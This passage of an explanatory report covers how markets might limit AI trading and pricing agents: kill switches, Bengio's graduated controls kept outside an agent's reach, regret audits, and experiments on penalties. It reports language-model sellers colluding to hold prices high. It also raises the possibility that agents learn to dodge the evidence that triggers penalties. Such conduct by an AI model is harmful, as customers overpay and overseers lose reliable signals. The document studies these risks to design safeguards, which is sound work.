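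To do this, traders have to know what a fund's holdings are worth and be able to trade them. If a fund holds 500 stocks and exchanges have paused trading in 2% of them, ten prices are missing. Many stocks had also opened late that morning. Traders who could not value a fund or hedge their purchases offered less for it or withdrew. At its lowest point, one fund that holds the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts had fallen more than 40%, while the index had fallen only about 5%.

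The pauses could then delay the recovery. Suppose a fund worth $100 has fallen to $65, and buyers push its price up by the maximum 10% before each pause. It needs five rises to get back to $100, with four pauses totaling 20 minutes in between. With a 5% band, it would need nine rises and eight pauses. A reopening auction could have corrected the price in one step, but exchange rules also limited how far some auctions could move it.

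The price band would have worked as intended in a test on one share, so this was largely an interaction harm, to which the safeguard itself contributed. The exchanges could still have foreseen the problem, without knowing anything about traders' programs, by simulating a morning with hundreds of simultaneous pauses. They later changed the rules so that a reopening auction that cannot match the waiting orders can run longer, with wider price limits. The pauses probably do not explain the whole episode, since some traders would have been cautious on such a morning anyway.

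### A market-wide limit on AI trading

In June 2026 Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a crash, but did not propose a design.

A switch that stopped only AI agents could make a crash worse. If the agents supplied many of the buy orders, other traders would have fewer buyers to sell to, as happened in 2010 when firms switched off their own systems. The exchange would also have to know which orders came from AI agents.

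Pausing all trading avoids both problems, but its record is mixed. American stock markets paused four times in March 2020 after falls of 7%, and on three of those days they closed even lower. A pause gives traders time to think, but it cannot reverse a justified fall. It may even speed up the fall if traders rush to sell before the market stops. China introduced market-wide pauses in January 2016, and regulators suspended them after prices hit the limits on two of the first four trading days.

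Bengio and colleagues describe a more gradual approach, in which an operator first slows an agent down, then pauses or isolates it, and shuts it down only if necessary. The controls have to be outside the agent's reach. In a market, slowing agents could weaken a feedback loop without removing all their buy orders. Bengio and colleagues also want operators to be able to reverse an agent's actions. This is harder in a market because every trade has another party, and fear of cancelled trades helped keep some firms away in 2010.

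The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control individual agents and the interactions among them. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, recognises that agents could put pressure on markets even if each one pursued its intended goals. The committee considers their use in the most important financial functions still limited, and wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority.

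Business Quarter also reports a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, published in October. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures count firms, not transactions, so they do not show how much of any market the agents could affect.

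*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, warned of collusion among trading agents and a loss of liquidity. *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that agents could move customers' deposits faster than banks can respond. A pause in trading would not prevent this, because deposits leave a bank through ordinary payments.

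### Auditing one seller's prices

Some interaction harms leave evidence in a single component's records. In 2024 the computer scientist Jason Hartline and colleagues proposed an audit of pricing programs based on such evidence. The auditor calculates a seller's regret, which is the extra profit the seller would have earned by charging other prices, given what its rivals charged.

Suppose both sellers in the two-price market described earlier charge 1.93 for 100 rounds and earn a total of 33.75 each. Either seller would have earned 36.79 by charging 1.47 while its rival still charged 1.93, so each has a regret of 3.04, or 0.0304 per round. If both charge 1.47, their regret is zero, because either would have earned less by charging 1.93.

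A seller that keeps its price high to avoid retaliation fails this audit, because the calculation takes the rival's prices as given. A seller that never discovered the profitable price cut also fails. The auditor therefore does not have to decide whether collusion was "genuine" or "spurious".

Hartline and colleagues use a strict measure called calibrated regret:

R = max over f of (1/T) × Σ [π(f(p(t)), t) − π(p(t), t)]

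Here p(t) is the price charged in round t, π(p, t) is the profit price p would have earned in that round, and T is the number of rounds. The rule f replaces each price with another, for example every 1.93 with 1.66. A program passes if no such rule would have raised its average profit by more than a small amount.

The audit examines one seller, but its data come from a real market where rivals respond, so it is more informative than a test against a fixed price. If every seller in Calvano's market passes, prices should end up near the competitive level.

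A pass by one seller alone is much less reassuring. In Arunachaleswaran's example, the first seller learned to charge 0.99 against a rival that mixed high and low prices. It would pass, because 0.99 was about the best price available to it. The second seller would fail, because it earned 0.21 per round and could have earned 0.98 by always charging 0.98. An auditor who examined only the first seller would find nothing wrong, even though the market's prices were very high.

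The audit can also fail the wrong seller. In the earlier example of a slow seller, A, and a fast one, B, A charges 1.64 because B's program responds with 1.55. A fails the audit because it would have earned more by charging about 1.51 if B's price had been fixed at 1.55. B passes because its program always gives the best reply, even though its speed leads A to charge more.

A seller could pass by exaggerating its costs. If its true cost is 1, it could defend a price of 1.93 by claiming a cost of about 1.54, because 1.93 would then be the best reply to a rival charging the same. Hartline and colleagues later acknowledged this weakness and suggested accepting only costs that are reasonable for the industry.

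The auditor also has to estimate how much would have sold at prices the seller did not charge. This is easier if the program sometimes varies its price and records the probability of each choice, but those experiments cost the seller some revenue. The audit needs enough data to distinguish regret from chance, so customers may overpay for some time before a program fails the audit.

### Penalties, new sellers and marketplace rules

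Regulators could also change what sellers gain from high prices. Garra tested three remedies on sellers that used DeepSeek-V3.1. The simplest, a warning in the agents' instructions, lowered prices but left some above the competitive level.

Garra then changed the agents' profits to reflect the damages a real seller could expect to pay for overcharging. This follows an older model by Harrington, in which damages lower the price a cartel eventually settles on because they increase with the overcharge, while a fixed fine does not affect that price.

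For example, suppose courts award three times the overcharge but catch only one case in six, so expected damages are half the overcharge. If the overcharge in Calvano's market is the amount by which the price exceeds 1.47, these damages lower the price that maximises the two sellers' joint profit from 1.93 to about 1.82. If courts catch one case in three, expected damages equal the whole overcharge, and sellers gain nothing by raising prices above 1.47.

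In Garra's experiment, the profit wording had led to the higher prices, but expected damages brought them close to the competitive level. Adding a seller that set its prices at random had a stronger effect. With both wordings, it pushed the agents' prices below the competitive level for such a market.

Garra calls this evidence preliminary. It comes from one model, and even without a remedy, about a quarter of the runs with the profit wording ended at or below the competitive price. To apply expected damages, a regulator would have to estimate the competitive price, which depends on costs and demand that perhaps only the sellers know. A random seller would need real goods to sell, and prices below the competitive level could drive some ordinary sellers out of business.

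In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested penalties that apply while agents are running. Pairs of language models, acting as firms, chose how much of several products to sell, and could raise their profits by dividing the products between them. The researchers wrote a "governance graph", a public set of rules that lists the states a firm can be in, which evidence leads to which penalty, and how a penalised firm can recover its standing.

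One program turned public market results into evidence of coordination. Another applied the listed penalties and kept a permanent log. Neither program changed the quantities that the agents chose.

The study covered six combinations of models and ran each set of rules 90 times.

| | No rules | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity of collusion, on the study's scale | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 5.6% |

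Written instructions forbidding the agents to collude did not reliably help. Both studies therefore suggest that penalties work better than instructions alone, though Garra's warning had some effect.

The governance graph may look more effective than it is. Its penalties and the study's measure of collusion both depend on market results. Agents may have learned to avoid the patterns that trigger penalties while still limiting competition in another way. Comparing the prices that customers paid would help check this.

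An online marketplace could enforce such rules because it sees every sale and can charge fees or suspend sellers. Two petrol stations with separate pricing programs have no common operator, so only a public authority could enforce them there.

### Who could be responsible?

Exchanges and marketplaces are well placed to oversee a combined system because they see all the orders placed with them and can change the rules. But their interests may differ from the public's. For example, a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale can earn more when prices are high. An exchange also cannot see what happens on other exchanges.

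Individual firms are easier to hold to account. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports a 2024 warning from Hall that heads of trading will be held responsible if AI trading goes wrong. That threat gives them a good reason to control their own programs. It works less well when many firms cause a loss by selling at the same moment, because no head of trading could have known or prevented what the others did.

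Britain also has a regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Breeden (2026) explains in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that an AI provider could come under this regime. In April 2026 the Treasury was still gathering evidence for its first decisions. The regime concerns service failures and disruptions, so it does not fit a model that works normally but leads 20 funds to make the same trade.

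A central bank can consider all the firms together. The letter answers a parliamentary committee that had called for AI-specific stress tests and accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden rejects this and says the Bank is developing AI scenarios to inform its system-wide exercises. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall said in October 2025 that the Bank would tend to raise any concerns with the firms first and then with regulators. That is reasonable for a gradual problem but far too slow for a crash that lasts minutes, so someone would have to agree on automatic limits beforehand.

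Reid and colleagues identify who is able to act on each risk, and find that nobody is responsible for some of them. Their framework contains no policy recommendations and does not commit the Australian government, which funded it, to any action.

### Data, costs and objections

Whoever took responsibility would need much better data than regulators have now. Business Quarter mentions three facts about a transaction: which system started it, whom that system represented, and what authority it had. To look for correlated behaviour, they would also need to know which models and versions firms used, and with what instructions and data. Records of cancelled orders would matter as well as those of completed trades, since the trading records from the 2010 crash could not show who had withdrawn their buy orders.

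Much of this information is confidential. If competitors could see it, they could use it to coordinate, which is close to what the government alleged in the RealPage case. A public body could collect the data and run the simulations itself, but it would then hold many firms' trading strategies and become an attractive target for hackers.

Some limits, such as a ban on matching rivals' price cuts, would weaken competition. Compulsory audits would burden small sellers more than large ones. If regulators approved only a few pricing or trading methods, more firms would use the same ones, which could make their behaviour more correlated.

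Joint tests would also slow deployment. If 20 firms each updated their agents once a month and every update required a joint test, they would need 240 tests a year, and an urgent repair might have to wait for other tests to finish. Testing all the current versions together every three months would take four tests a year, but some new combinations would run untested for weeks.

Computing for Garra's full set of experiments cost only about $100, although a realistic financial market would cost far more to simulate. Having a person approve every action would be a simpler safeguard, but Breeden thinks this is unlikely to be realistic for AI agents.

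Since AI agents still have a limited role in the most important financial functions, strict limits now could do more harm than they prevent. The committee's plan accounts for this by increasing safeguards as agents gain authority. That depends on regulators noticing when agents' authority grows, but the joint survey of AI use normally takes place only every two years.
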